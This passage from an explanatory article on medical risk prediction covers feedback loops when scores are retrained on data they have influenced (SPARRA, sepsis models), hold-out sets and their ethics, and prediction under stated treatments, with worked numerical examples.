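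Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by running the second version at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in the northeastern United States, without showing clinicians the scores. The AUC was 0.89 under the same definition of sepsis, and it did not fall when they counted only scores from before the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic. It fell to 0.75 for scores from before the first lactate test, although they report in their discussion no significant loss of accuracy before doctors recognised sepsis. The fall may not be due to leakage. Average precision, which measures how often flagged patients have sepsis across all thresholds, rose from 0.24 to 0.38 in the same analysis, which suggests that the restriction left a sicker group of patients, who are harder to tell apart. Wong and colleagues found little or no drop before lactate orders.

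The second version therefore probably identifies many patients before their doctors act, with median warning times from 1.4 to 7.1 hours across the four health systems. Neither study measured whether the warnings saved lives. Dutta and colleagues could not have, because no clinician saw the scores, and Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure deaths.

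## What happens when a score is retrained on data it has already changed?

Scores go out of date as populations and treatments change, so modellers retrain them on newer records. If staff acted on the old score during the years those records cover, the new score will reflect the effects of their actions.

Public Health Scotland faced this problem with SPARRA (Scottish Patients at Risk of Readmission and Admission), which estimates a person's chance of an emergency hospital admission in the next 12 months. The agency calculates the score every month for about 80% of residents, according to the Vallejos Group's *Predicting emergency admissions in Scotland*. Family doctors can look up their patients' scores and offer extra care to those at high risk.

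Version 3 came into use in 2012, and its formula then stayed the same. Liley, Bohner and colleagues built version 4 from the 2013 to 2018 records of 4.8 million people (*Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, 2024). Doctors could see version 3 scores throughout those years.

Suppose people with a certain combination of prescriptions have a 30% risk of an emergency admission. Version 3 gives them a score of 30%, their doctors arrange extra follow-up, and the risk falls to 20%. Version 4, fitted to those records, gives the same people a score of 20%, which is accurate only while doctors keep acting on version 3. Doctors who see only version 4 may turn their attention to another group with a score of 25%, and the first group's risk would then go back up to 30%.

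In tests, version 4 had an AUC of 0.799, compared with 0.781 for version 3. The 50,000 people version 4 ranked highest included about 4,000 more who went on to have an emergency admission or die than version 3's top 50,000 did. But those tests used the same records, from patients whose doctors could already see version 3's scores. Only version 4 was fitted to that situation, which could account for some of the improvement.

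### Showing the higher of two scores

Liley and colleagues write that, ideally, doctors would act on the version 3 score, then look at the version 4 score and act again. Version 4 would then be used under the conditions it was fitted to. Liley and colleagues consider this impractical and propose showing doctors only the higher of the two scores. In the example above, doctors would still see 30%.

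This rule tends to overstate risk because it takes the higher of two estimates. Suppose the true risk is 20%, and each version of the score is equally likely to give 15% or 25%, independently of the other. Each version is right on average, but the higher of the two will be 25% three times out of four, for an average of 22.5%. The rule also treats a fall in risk the same way whether it came from doctors' responses or from something else. If the first group's risk had fallen because of a better drug, the correct score would be 20%, but doctors would still see 30%.

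Liley and colleagues describe the loss of discrimination and calibration as mild. Some of that loss would appear even if the rule worked perfectly, because a score of 30% looks wrong in records where doctors have already lowered the risk to 20%. The rule also gets more complicated with every update, since doctors' responses to versions 3 and 4 would both affect the data for version 5.

The paper does not estimate how much version 3 had changed admissions. The effect may have been small. In Wales, practices rarely opened the similar PRISM score, and admissions did not fall.

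It is not clear which score Scottish doctors now see. Liley and colleagues wrote only that doctors "could receive" the higher of the version 3 and version 4 scores, and they refer to version 4's deployment in both the future and the past tense. According to the University of Edinburgh's *AI tool predicts risk of emergency hospital visits* (2024), Public Health Scotland was going to start promoting the updated model. The Vallejos Group, which helped to develop it, says version 4 will soon replace version 3. Neither source mentions showing doctors the higher score. If version 4 simply replaced version 3, scores could now be too low for patients whom doctors had been helping because of their old scores.

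### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues put this problem in a general form in a 2020 paper. In their notation, θ is a model, meaning a formula with particular weights. Once people use the model, the data follow a distribution D(θ) that depends on it. L(θ, D(φ)) is the average error of model θ on the data that result from using model φ. Ordinary training finds the model with the lowest error on a fixed set of data, but here the new model changes the data again as soon as people use it.

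Kehrenberg and colleagues distinguish two goals that a modeller might have.

- A model is *performatively stable* if no other model does better on the data it produces. In symbols, L(θ, D(θ)) ≤ L(θ′, D(θ)) for every other model θ′. Retraining leaves a stable model as it was.
- A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest error once each model's own influence is counted. In symbols, L(θ, D(θ)) ≤ L(θ′, D(θ′)) for every other model θ′.

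Neither stability nor optimality implies the other. Modellers can check whether a model is stable by retraining it on the data it has produced. To check whether it is optimal, they would need to know what data every other possible model would have produced, so optimal models are usually much harder to find.

Suppose a group of patients have identical features, so the model is just one number, the published score. Doctors do more for patients with higher scores, which lowers the actual risk to 40% minus half the score. Before there is any score, the risk is 40%, so the first version is 40%. Publishing it lowers the risk to 20%, which becomes the second version. Doctors then do less, and the risk rises to 30%. The next versions are 25% and 27.5%, and the series settles at 26.7%, which is called stable because the score equals the risk it produces.

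The first column of the table follows this case through five versions, and the others show what happens when people respond differently.

| Version | Risk is 0.4 minus half the score | Risk is 0.4 minus 1.5 times the score | Treatment only at scores of 30% or more | Risk is 0.3 plus half the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| 2 | 20% | 0% | 20% | 45% |
| 3 | 30% | 40% | 40% | 52.5% |
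| 4 | 25% | 0% | 20% | 56.3% |
| 5 | 27.5% | 40% | 40% | 58.1% |
| Eventually | 26.7% | Keeps switching | Keeps switching | 60% |

In the second column, each extra point on the score lowers the risk by 1.5 points until the risk reaches zero. A score of 16% would be stable, but retraining would never reach it, even from a starting score of 17%. Each new version would be further from 16% than the last, alternately below and above it, until the scores were switching between 0% and 40%.

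Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, prove that this pattern occurs generally when higher scores lead to more intervention and intervention lowers risk. Successive versions of the score alternate above and below a single balance point. They settle there if risk changes gradually enough as the score changes. If the slope of risk against score is steeper than 1 at that point, as in the second column, they end up switching between two values. The proof assumes that modellers retrain each version only on data from a new group of people, and that nothing else changes between versions.

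A treatment threshold can have the same effect as a slope steeper than 1. In the third column, the risk is 40% without treatment and 20% with it, and doctors treat anyone with a score of at least 30%. The first version of the score is 40%, so everyone gets treatment and the risk falls to 20%. The second version is 20%, so nobody gets treatment and the risk returns to 40%. No stable score exists, because any score of 30% or more produces a risk of 20%, and any lower score produces a risk of 40%. If modellers retrain once a year, these patients go without treatment every other year. Pooling the data from all past years doesn't solve the problem, because the pooled average stays around 30% and treatment still ends up starting and stopping.

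### Why a stable score can be a bad one

If retraining no longer changes a score, this only means that the score predicts the results of its own use, though its stability may make it look trustworthy. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a patient whose risk of heart disease is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment. If a score of 30% leads doctors to give a milder treatment that lowers the risk to 30%, the score is stable and accurate, but the patient gets less treatment than a 50% risk would justify.

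The last column of the table shows a worse hypothetical case, in which doctors make less effort for patients who seem likely to die, so the risk of death is 0.3 plus half the score. Repeated retraining raises the score from 30% to 60%, and deaths rise from 30 in 100 before the score was used to 60 in 100. The gap between predicted and observed deaths halves with each version, so a team that checked only calibration would see steady improvement. The invented ECMO model in an earlier section became more accurate in a similar way, as patients who might have survived on the machine dropped out of its data.

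An optimal model need not be good for patients either, because "optimal" refers only to prediction error. A common measure of error is the squared difference between the score and the outcome, which counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if not. In the first column's case, the stable score of 26.7% has an average squared error of 0.196. The lowest possible error is 0.189, at a score of 32.5%, when only 23.75% of patients have the outcome. Overstating the risk lowers the error because doctors respond by preventing more cases, and rarer outcomes are easier to predict.

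Here the optimal score happens to be better for patients than the stable one, but in the last column's case it is far worse. The error there is lowest, at 0.20, when the score is 100%, and 80 patients in 100 then die. At the stable score of 60%, the error is 0.24 and 60 in 100 die. A later section considers what this means for rewarding an AI system for accuracy.

A health service usually wants to prevent as many bad outcomes as it can with the treatment it can afford. Liley and colleagues show by a counterexample that retraining does not generally achieve this, even when the scores settle.

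### How updating introduces bias

Lenert, Matheny and Walsh warned in 2019 that a prognostic model's measured performance would fall if people responded to it effectively. The usual reaction to falling performance is to retrain the model, which makes sense if the cause is external, such as an ageing population. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish such external changes from changes caused by people using the model, but retraining treats both the same way.

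Liley and colleagues illustrate the resulting bias with a drug that makes emergency admission more likely. A score gives patients on the drug a higher risk, and doctors who see high scores take their patients off it. The next version is trained on each patient's features at the time of scoring and what happened to them later. These patients are therefore recorded as taking the drug, but their admission rate is lower because they stopped. The new score will underestimate the drug's danger, and doctors who rely on it may leave future patients on the drug.

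They also prove that measured performance can fall when the modelling method improves. A health service that compared two methods by their measured performance might therefore reject the better one.

Vaid and colleagues simulated these effects using data from 130,000 critical care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes three scenarios.

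- **Retraining a model after use.** This could improve performance at first, but could also make it worse, because the model's use had disrupted the link between patients' condition on arrival and their outcomes.
- **Building a second model after the first is in use.** A model that helps doctors prevent sepsis also prevents some of the deaths that would have followed. A new model for predicting death will then learn from records in which the signs of coming sepsis look less deadly than they are.
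- **Using two models at once.** When doctors act on one model's predictions, the other's may no longer apply. The second model would need fresh data on each patient, which can be expensive or impractical.

The second scenario could cause harm by leading a model to underestimate risk. Suppose that 20 of 100 patients with a certain blood result develop sepsis, and 10 of those 20 die. Alerts then halve the sepsis cases, and so the deaths. A model built from the new records puts the risk of death at 5%. That is correct while the alerts continue, but if the hospital turns them off, or another hospital without alerts buys the model, the true risk will be 10%.

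The simulation used real admissions, but the researchers set the effect of acting on each prediction. It therefore shows that retraining can fail on realistic data, but not how often hospitals have made a model worse by retraining it. Vaid recommends that health systems track which patients' care a prediction has influenced.

Such records would help, but modellers still could not simply retrain on scored patients who received no treatment. Doctors will usually have treated the patients who looked worst, so a score fitted to the rest would underestimate risk, just as a score fitted only to released defendants can.

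### Hold-out sets

A more reliable source of data is a *hold-out set*, a group of people whose scores are withheld from their doctors. The doctors treat them as they would if the score did not exist, with all the same treatments available. Modellers then retrain the score on this group alone. If they choose its members at random, the new score estimates the risk under ordinary care without a score. That differs from the untreated risk, because doctors will treat some of these people on their own judgement.

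The group needs to be large enough to produce a good score, but everyone in it goes without the score's benefits. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues express the trade-off as a total cost:

total cost = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n)

N is the total number of people, and n is the number held out from the score. k₁ is the average harm per person without a score, and k₂(n) is the average harm per person with a score fitted to n people. Harm could be measured by counting deaths or cases of a disease. As n grows, k₂(n) falls, quickly at first and then more slowly. The best n is the one at which holding out one more person would harm that person as much as the slightly better score would help, in total, everyone who gets it.

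Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues use the example of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure in pregnancy. Aspirin makes it less likely but carries a slight risk of its own, so doctors use a score called ASPRE to help decide who should take it. If the score were refitted every five years in a population of five million with 80,000 pregnancies a year, each refit would involve about 400,000 pregnancies. The researchers assume that the 10% of women at highest estimated risk take aspirin.

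Their main method gives a best hold-out size of 10,271 women (90% confidence interval 8,103 to 12,438), or 2.6% of the total, with 8,172 expected cases of pre-eclampsia. A second method, which assumes less about how the score improves with more data, gives 13,313 women and 8,164 cases. The expected cases are nearly equal, so the exact size matters little within this range. They advise choosing a larger group, because expected cases can rise more steeply when the group is too small than when it is too large. These figures are only illustrative, since the score's improvement with more data was estimated from synthetic records.

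The calculation also gives a rough estimate of the harm to the women held out. The paper gives two figures for the rate of pre-eclampsia without the score, 2.2% and 2.35%. At the lower rate, holding out 10,271 women would lead to about 17 extra cases among them, and at the higher rate about 32. Using the score for everyone else would prevent several hundred cases or more.

Larger populations need proportionally smaller hold-out sets. If the score's error falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the size of the hold-out set, the best n grows with the square root of the population N, so four times as many people need a hold-out set only twice as large. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also find that, with well-chosen hold-out sets and update times, the harm from imperfect scores grows in proportion to N^(2/3). It grows at least in proportion to N if modellers never update the score, or if they retrain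 it on people whose doctors used it. With a thousand times as many people, the harm would be 100 times as great under the first strategy and at least 1,000 times as great under the other two.

This result depends on several assumptions. One is that a score does more good the closer it is to the risk people would face without a score. This is often plausible but, as the earlier examples show, not always true. Another is that the score does not affect the care of people in the hold-out set. A doctor who has seen hundreds of scores may learn which patients tend to have high ones and treat held-out patients accordingly. Holding out whole clinics would reduce this problem, as it does in cluster-randomised trials.

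The result also assumes that risks change enough over time to make updating worthwhile. In Scotland they may change slowly. For their work on SPARRA, Liley and colleagues fitted a model to data from around 2014 and found no significant loss of performance when they used it to make new predictions up to 2017. Where risks change this slowly, a service could go years between updates and hold people out only for a period before each one.

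### Is it ethical to withhold a score?

The obvious objection to a hold-out set is that doctors should use any information that would help their patients. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, explain why the usual defence of randomised trials does not apply. Researchers can justify a trial because nobody yet knows which treatment is better. But if a score is known to help, a hold-out set withholds that help from some patients, and if it doesn't help, there is no reason to keep using it.

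Supporters of hold-out sets mainly reply that the alternatives also harm patients. Without a hold-out set, a health service must either keep an ageing score or retrain it on data that its use has changed. Either choice can make scores inaccurate for everybody, and retraining may underestimate the risk of the patients who most need attention. A hold-out set confines the harm to a smaller group, who go without the score but still have their doctors' judgement and access to every treatment.

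This reply is stronger for some scores than for others. People held out of SPARRA for a year could benefit from a better version the next year. In the pre-eclampsia example, the women who go without the score bear the risk, and the benefit goes mostly to women who become pregnant later.

Asking for consent would respect patients' choices, but volunteers tend to differ from other people, and a score fitted to them may work badly for groups that rarely volunteer. Random selection avoids this bias but takes the choice away from patients, and could damage trust if they found out later. Holding out whole clinics or districts gives everyone in the same place the same care, but a patient's care then depends on where they live. Chislett and colleagues do not think any of these methods is right for every score.

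They consider it defensible to use a hold-out set without patients' consent for SPARRA, where the outcome is usually months away and the score is a small part of a doctor's decision. For the Epic sepsis model, they reject a hold-out set even with consent, as "a gross violation of widely accepted clinical research ethics". Sepsis can kill within hours, and hospital patients may be too ill to give meaningful consent. But a hold-out set tends to be needed most where the objection to it is strongest, because an inaccurate score also does the most harm where the outcome is most serious.

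The argument about sepsis depends on the score helping patients, which was doubtful for Epic's first version. In the Michigan data, that version ranked patients no better than chance before doctors had begun to act. Withholding such a score may not harm patients and could spare them false alarms. A hospital can also collect clean data before it starts using a score, as Mass General Brigham did when it ran Epic's second version without showing clinicians the results. Nobody loses a service they already had, but the data will go out of date, and the hospital will face the same choice when it next needs to retrain.

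## Can a score predict what would happen under a stated treatment?

In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to find pneumonia patients who could safely recover at home. They fitted several kinds of model to hospital records to estimate each patient's risk of death. One method produced if-then rules, one of which assigned patients with asthma a lower estimated risk than other patients.

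Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model that gave asthmatic patients with pneumonia a lower predicted risk of death. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that fewer of them died than average. The low scores were accurate for patients who got that care. If doctors had sent asthmatic patients home because of their scores, those patients would have lost the treatment that lowered their risk.

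The project's most accurate models were neural networks, but the team decided against using them on patients. The team knew several ways to fix the asthma problem but could not inspect the networks for similar problems. The simpler logistic regression had the same fault, but anyone could see its negative weight for asthma and change it to zero or a positive value. Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to records from the project and found the asthma pattern again. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, who may also have received earlier or more aggressive care.

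Changing a weight by hand removes a known mistake, but the modeller has to guess the new weight. A weight of zero would give asthmatic patients the same risk as similar patients without asthma, which is probably still too low. The main alternative, *prediction under interventions* (also called counterfactual prediction), estimates a person's risk under each stated course of action, such as 5% with intensive care and 20% without it. The target changes from P(Y=1 | X) to P(Y(a)=1 | X) for each action a.

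Ordinary risk is still useful. Caruana (2022) notes that the unedited pneumonia model is good for a health insurer, which wants to know what will happen to patients under usual care.

### The two risks in one set of records

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 asthmatic patients with pneumonia. Of the 900 who received intensive care, 45 died, and of the 100 who did not, 20 died. The ordinary risk is 6.5% (65 in 1,000), well below the death rate of about 11% among all patients in the Pittsburgh project's records, so asthma looks protective.

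If the doctors' choice of whom to treat was unrelated to the patients' prospects, intensive care lowers the risk of death by 15 percentage points, from 20% to 5%. A hospital that sent home everyone with a score below 10% would send all these patients home. If going home carries the same risk as going without intensive care, about 200 in 1,000 would die instead of 65.

### Shortcuts that give the wrong answer

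Including treatment as one of a score's features and switching it between "yes" and "no" may not show what would happen under each option. In *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025) tested this with PREDICT, a New Zealand model of heart disease and stroke fitted to the records of more than 400,000 people. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood pressure drugs, the model gives a five-year risk of 15%. With the drug input switched to "no", the predicted risk falls to 11%.

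She should not stop taking her drugs. People usually take them because a doctor has diagnosed high blood pressure, and that diagnosis raises the risk of heart disease but is not in the model. The drug input therefore partly stands in for the diagnosis, which she would still have if she stopped them.

Fitting the model only to people who don't take the drugs would not help, because they tend to be healthier than she is, so the prediction would again be about 11%. The same mistake appears in research on ECMO, the machine that does the work of the lungs. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies of models that predict outcomes on ECMO. All 58 used only patients who had been put on the machine, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whom to put on it.

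A score that ignores treatment predicts the ordinary risk, which includes the effect of any treatment people go on to receive. QRISK3, the score used with Britain's 10% threshold for cholesterol-lowering treatment, has this problem because its developers did not account for people who started taking statins during the ten years of follow-up. A low score may therefore partly reflect statins that similar people went on to take, and some people below the threshold may have an untreated risk above it.

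### How to estimate the risk under each action

Van Geloven and colleagues recommend that modellers begin by defining the decision. This means stating what the treatment options are, which patients could reasonably receive any of them, when the doctor chooses, and over what period the outcome is counted. For pneumonia, the doctor might choose whether to give intensive care when the patient arrives at hospital, and the outcome might be death within 30 days.

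The score's features should date from before the treatment. For example, a model of COVID-19 deaths among 17 million British adults gave smokers a lower risk than non-smokers, probably in part because it also included respiratory diseases, which smoking can cause. The model therefore attributed some of the harm of smoking to those diseases. The researchers had warned against interpreting the result causally, but France nearly left smokers out of its policy of shielding vulnerable people.

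Next, modellers list the factors that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. They need data on all of them for the estimation, even if the doctor who later uses the score won't have all of it.

They can then reweight the records so each untreated patient also represents similar patients who were treated. Among the 1,000 asthmatic patients, the chance of going untreated was 1 in 10, so each untreated patient counts ten times. The 20 deaths among untreated patients become 200 in 1,000, or 20% as before, because the calculation uses no other information about the patients.

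Suppose the hospital also recorded how severe each case was, and doctors had left mostly mild cases untreated. The totals in this table are the same as before.

| | Severe | Mild | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Deaths among treated patients | 37 of 580 | 8 of 320 | 45 of 900 |
| Deaths among untreated patients | 8 of 20 | 12 of 80 | 20 of 100 |
| Chance of going untreated | 1 in 30 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 10 |
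| Expected deaths if nobody were treated | 8 × 30 = 240 | 12 × 5 = 60 | 300 |

The untreated risk is now 30%, because the few severe cases that went untreated represent a large group. A score that uses severity as a feature would give 40% for severe cases and 15% for mild ones.

Modellers can also reach this answer by modelling the outcome directly. They fit a formula to the untreated patients, which here gives 40% and 15%, and apply it to everyone: 40% of 600 plus 15% of 400 is 300 deaths. With dozens of features, both the formula and the weights will contain errors. A *doubly robust* estimate combines the two methods and gives the right average if either is correct:

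estimate = average of [ m(X) + (1 − T) × (Y − m(X)) ÷ (1 − π(X)) ]

Here m(X) is the formula's predicted risk of death without treatment, π(X) is the chance of treatment, T is 1 for treated patients and 0 for others, and Y is 1 for patients who died. Suppose the formula wrongly predicts a 20% risk for everyone, for a total of 200 deaths. Among the 20 severe untreated cases, it predicts 4 deaths, but 8 occurred. Each of these cases has a weight of 30, so the 4 extra deaths add 120 to the total. Among the 80 mild untreated cases, it predicts 16 deaths, but 12 occurred. Each of these has a weight of 5, so the 4 fewer deaths subtract 20. The corrected total is 300. If the weights are also wrong and every untreated patient counts ten times, the corrections cancel out and the total stays at 200.

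Predicting risk under a stated treatment is much easier with data from a randomised trial of that treatment. According to Lin, Sperrin and colleagues (2021), in *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions*, modellers can fit one formula to the people who received the treatment and another to those who did not. But trials are often small and exclude many of the patients whom doctors see. If people stop taking the drug partway through a trial, modellers must also adjust the data to estimate what patients' risk would be if they took it for years.

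### When the assumptions fail

All these estimates from records assume that the data include everything that influenced both treatment and outcome. If nobody had recorded severity, the estimate for the asthmatic patients would have stayed at 20% instead of rising to 30%. Nothing in the remaining data would have revealed the error, and adding more patients would not have helped.

Every kind of patient must also have had some chance of each action, a condition statisticians call *positivity*. The Pittsburgh records did not meet it at all, because they covered only patients admitted to hospital. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) tested sets of rules for finding low-risk patients. One set picked out 1,521 of 4,352 patients, of whom 15 died, about the 1% death rate that the project's doctors considered acceptable.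 But all 1,521 had been treated in hospital, so no method could estimate from these records alone how many would have died at home.

In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) stated their assumption that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They considered a trial that sent patients home at random, but rejected it as unethical because some severely ill people would have gone without hospital care.

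A successful score can create the same gap in later records. Suppose doctors adopt a correct score and then give intensive care to all but 2 of the next 1,000 asthmatic patients. Each of those two would stand for 500 people, so the estimated untreated risk could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If doctors treated everyone, the untreated risk couldn't be estimated from these records. The hold-out sets described in the previous section help only if doctors who can't see the score would leave some of these patients untreated.

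*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) suggests leaving out cases in which the decision is nearly certain, since nobody needs a score for them. This is reasonable as long as people keep making those decisions as before. But doctors were already nearly certain to treat asthmatic patients aggressively, for example, and some of those patients could have died if a score had led to less aggressive care.

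Finally, the action must be well defined. "No intensive care" could mean a bed on an ordinary ward or being sent home with a prescription, and these carry different risks. "Losing weight" is vaguer, since people lose weight through dieting, surgery or illness. One person's treatment must also not change another's outcome. Coston and colleagues think this is a reasonable assumption for investigations of different families, and they count all the children in a family as having received the same decision.

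### Child-protection calls in Allegheny County

Coston and colleagues applied the method to more than 30,000 calls to Allegheny County's child-protection hotline. The action was opening an investigation, and the outcome was another report about the child within six months. They did not use foster care, the main outcome that the county's own score predicts, because the records show it only for investigated families.

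They fitted an ordinary model to all the calls, to estimate ordinary risk, and an untreated-risk model only to calls that had not led to an investigation, to estimate the risk without one. The ordinary model did better when tested against what actually happened, and the two were about equal on the uninvestigated calls alone. The untreated-risk model did better in a doubly robust test, which estimates how all the families would have fared without an investigation. In that test, the ordinary model's scores were too low.

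That last test is not independent evidence, because it uses the untreated-risk model to help fill in the missing outcomes and assumes that the data include everything relevant that the call screeners knew. Coston and colleagues think this assumption is plausible because the records held most of the information that screeners use, but accept that nobody can test it.

Two further checks avoid some of this circularity by using social workers' later decisions. At the rate of investigation then in use, about half of all calls, the ordinary model would have flagged just over half of the cases in which a child later went into foster care, and the untreated-risk model would have flagged 73%. Among investigated families, the ordinary model predicted foster care with an AUC of 0.48, slightly worse than chance, and the untreated-risk model with an AUC of 0.62. Foster care is a flawed measure of danger,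 but a useful risk score would probably predict it better than chance.

The choice of target also affects tests of fairness. Coston and colleagues imagine a school where every pupil who sees a tutor passes the exam, but only boys can see one. A score that perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor seems to raise more false alarms for boys, because some of the boys it flags get tutored and pass. In Allegheny, Black families were more likely to be investigated. The untreated-risk score looked badly calibrated by race when tested against actual outcomes, but well calibrated in the doubly robust test.

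### Heart disease

Different methods can give quite different predictions for the same patients. *Making predictions under interventions* (Lin, Poppe and colleagues, 2024) compared three methods using the PREDICT records of 453,451 New Zealanders. The first changed an input in an ordinary model, such as "smoker" to "ex-smoker". The second estimated effects by reweighting the records, and the third took effects from published studies.

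| Change | Median five-year risk without it | Range of estimates with it |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping smoking | 3.9% | 2.5% to 2.8% |
| Lowering blood pressure | 4.9% | 3.2% to 4.5% |
| Lowering cholesterol | 3.1% | 2.2% to 2.8% |

Simply changing an input to the score gave the lowest estimates for smoking and cholesterol, but for blood pressure, both the lowest and highest estimates came from methods designed to estimate causal effects. By these estimates, lowering blood pressure reduces the median risk by either 0.4 or 1.7 percentage points, a difference that might well change the decision of a patient weighing up side effects.

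The reweighting could use only the 110,250 people who came back for another assessment within two years. They were sicker, and 29% had diabetes, compared with 5% of the rest. Lin and colleagues adjusted for this, but the adjustment depends on having recorded why people came back.

*A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of four million British patients to address a problem that arises when a patient returns. Its example is Jane, an invented 65-year-old woman with diabetes and a systolic blood pressure of 140. The table shows her ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease.

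| Model | With blood pressure drugs | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, drug input switched | 17.7% | 15.3% |
| Drug effect taken from trials, first visit | 12.8% | 17.3% |
| Same model three months later, after her pressure falls to 120 | 11.1% | 15.0% |
| Model using her pressure before treatment, both visits | 13.0% | 17.5% |

The ordinary model makes the drugs look harmful. Fixing their effect at the value found in trials corrects this but creates a new error at the second visit. The drugs work mainly by lowering blood pressure, so a model that includes both the drugs and the lower pressure counts some of their benefit twice. The last model avoids this by still using her pre-treatment pressure of 140.

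Another version of the model can compare several options. It puts Jane's risk at 16.9% if she changes nothing, 10.7% if drugs lower her blood pressure to 120, 12.6% if she takes statins and 15.2% if she diets and lowers her body mass index by five points. To make these estimates, Sperrin and colleagues assume, but have not tested, that a given fall in blood pressure has the same effect on heart disease however a patient achieves it.

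### How to check a prediction about something that did not happen

A score for untreated risk should match what would happen if nobody were treated, but records show that outcome only for people who went untreated. Keogh and van Geloven (2024), in *Prediction Under Interventions*, cite a review that found 13 studies of such predictions, none of which had assessed how well the predictions performed.

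The simplest check compares predictions with outcomes in the untreated patients only, and it can mislead. Suppose a score uses asthma but not severity, and correctly gives all 1,000 patients in the invented example an untreated risk of 30%. Only 20 of the 100 untreated patients died, so the score appears to overstate the risk by half. The check is wrong here because those 100 patients were mostly mild cases.

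Keogh and van Geloven propose reweighting the validation data as well. For treatments that can start at any time, such as statins, they follow each person only while that person keeps to the course of action in question. Someone who starts a statin in year three counts as untreated until then, and then leaves the comparison. Similar people who stay off statins get more weight to compensate. Modellers can then calculate calibration and discrimination from the weighted data. In the asthma example, the weighting restores the 30%.

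The method needs the same assumptions as the original estimate. If doctors acted on something nobody recorded, the score and its validation can agree because both are wrong in the same direction.

Sperrin and colleagues faced these difficulties. In their main tests, the model that compares several options was very well calibrated, with an average error of about 0.1 percentage points. But those tests adjusted people's outcomes using the same assumed drug effects as the model, so they could not show whether those effects were right. Varying the assumed effects changed the overall results very little, perhaps because only about 7% of the patients were taking blood pressure drugs at the start.

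The researchers also tried Keogh and van Geloven's method, and the model then looked poorly calibrated. This doesn't prove that the model was wrong, because a few people had enormous weights and the result rested on a small fraction of the sample. Estimates of the drugs' effects under the same assumptions came out reversed, which suggests that the records still lacked some of doctors' reasons for prescribing the drugs.

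### Is a plain score safer?

These results support a serious argument for keeping the plain score. A hospital can check predictions of ordinary risk against its records, at least before anyone acts on the score. A prediction under interventions can be wrong in ways that no amount of data from the same source will reveal, and it may be more persuasive. A patient told that a drug would cut her risk from 16.9% to 10.7% will probably take both figures as facts, although the second depends on assumptions that neither she nor her doctor has seen. A careful doctor with a plain score at least knows that it does not predict the effect of treatment.

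People still use plain scores to decide on treatment, and doing so involves an assumption of its own. With no assumptions, the records of the 1,000 asthmatic patients show only that the untreated risk is between 2% and 92%, since anywhere from none to all of the 900 treated patients might have died without intensive care. If intensive care never kills a patient who would have lived without it, the 45 treated patients who died would also have died untreated, and the untreated risk is at least 65 in 1,000, or 6.5%. This minimum equals the ordinary risk, so a doctor who uses the plain score as the risk of going without intensive care is assuming that it saved nobody. That is the most dangerous assumption to make when considering whether to withhold it.

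An adjusted estimate of 20% would still be too low if the true figure were 30%, but the doctor would not send these patients home at either figure. Editing a plain score by hand, as the Pittsburgh team could do with the asthma weight, also relies on a causal judgement, and it corrects only the errors that somebody notices.

The plain score therefore seems the better choice when care will stay as it is, as for an insurer or a hospital planning bed numbers. For deciding whether to treat, prediction under interventions is better in principle, but how far to trust it depends on where the estimate of the treatment effect comes from. Blood pressure drugs have been through many trials, so Sperrin and colleagues could recognise that their reversed effects were wrong. Coston and colleagues had no such benchmark for the effect of investigating a family. Lin and colleagues recommend that modellers state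 their causal assumptions and report how much the answer changes under different methods. For blood pressure in New Zealand, that would mean showing doctors a range instead of one number.

Better predictions may also change nothing. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot in which randomly chosen caseworkers received a tool that recommended the employment programme with the greatest estimated effect for each jobseeker, but the caseworkers largely ignored it.

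Cooper and colleagues proposed a test of their pneumonia models that would take this into account and not depend on their assumption about home care. They would randomly choose which doctors could see the predictions, then compare how many patients each group treated at home and how those patients fared.

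## Should help go to the people at highest risk or to those it would help most?

A service with too few places has to decide whom to help first. It can rank people by their risk without help, or by how much help would reduce that risk.

Suppose there are 100 places and two groups of 100 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without help | 60% | 30% |
| Risk with help | 55% | 15% |
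| Events averted if this group gets the places | 5 | 15 |
| Total events in both groups | 85 | 75 |

Ranking by risk gives every place to group A, while ranking by benefit gives them all to group B. Serving group B averts ten more events than serving group A, but it leaves the people at highest risk without help.

### When the two rules agree

If help lowers everyone's risk by the same proportion, the people at highest risk also gain the most. Help that halved risk would avert 30 of the 60 events in group A and 15 of the 30 in group B, so both rules would choose A. The rules also agree when help prevents almost every event, because the benefit is then about equal to the untreated risk. Liu and colleagues give the example of a Los Angeles scheme that offers cash to people predicted to be about to become homeless. If the cash nearly always keeps people housed, it is enough to predict who would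 lose their home without it.

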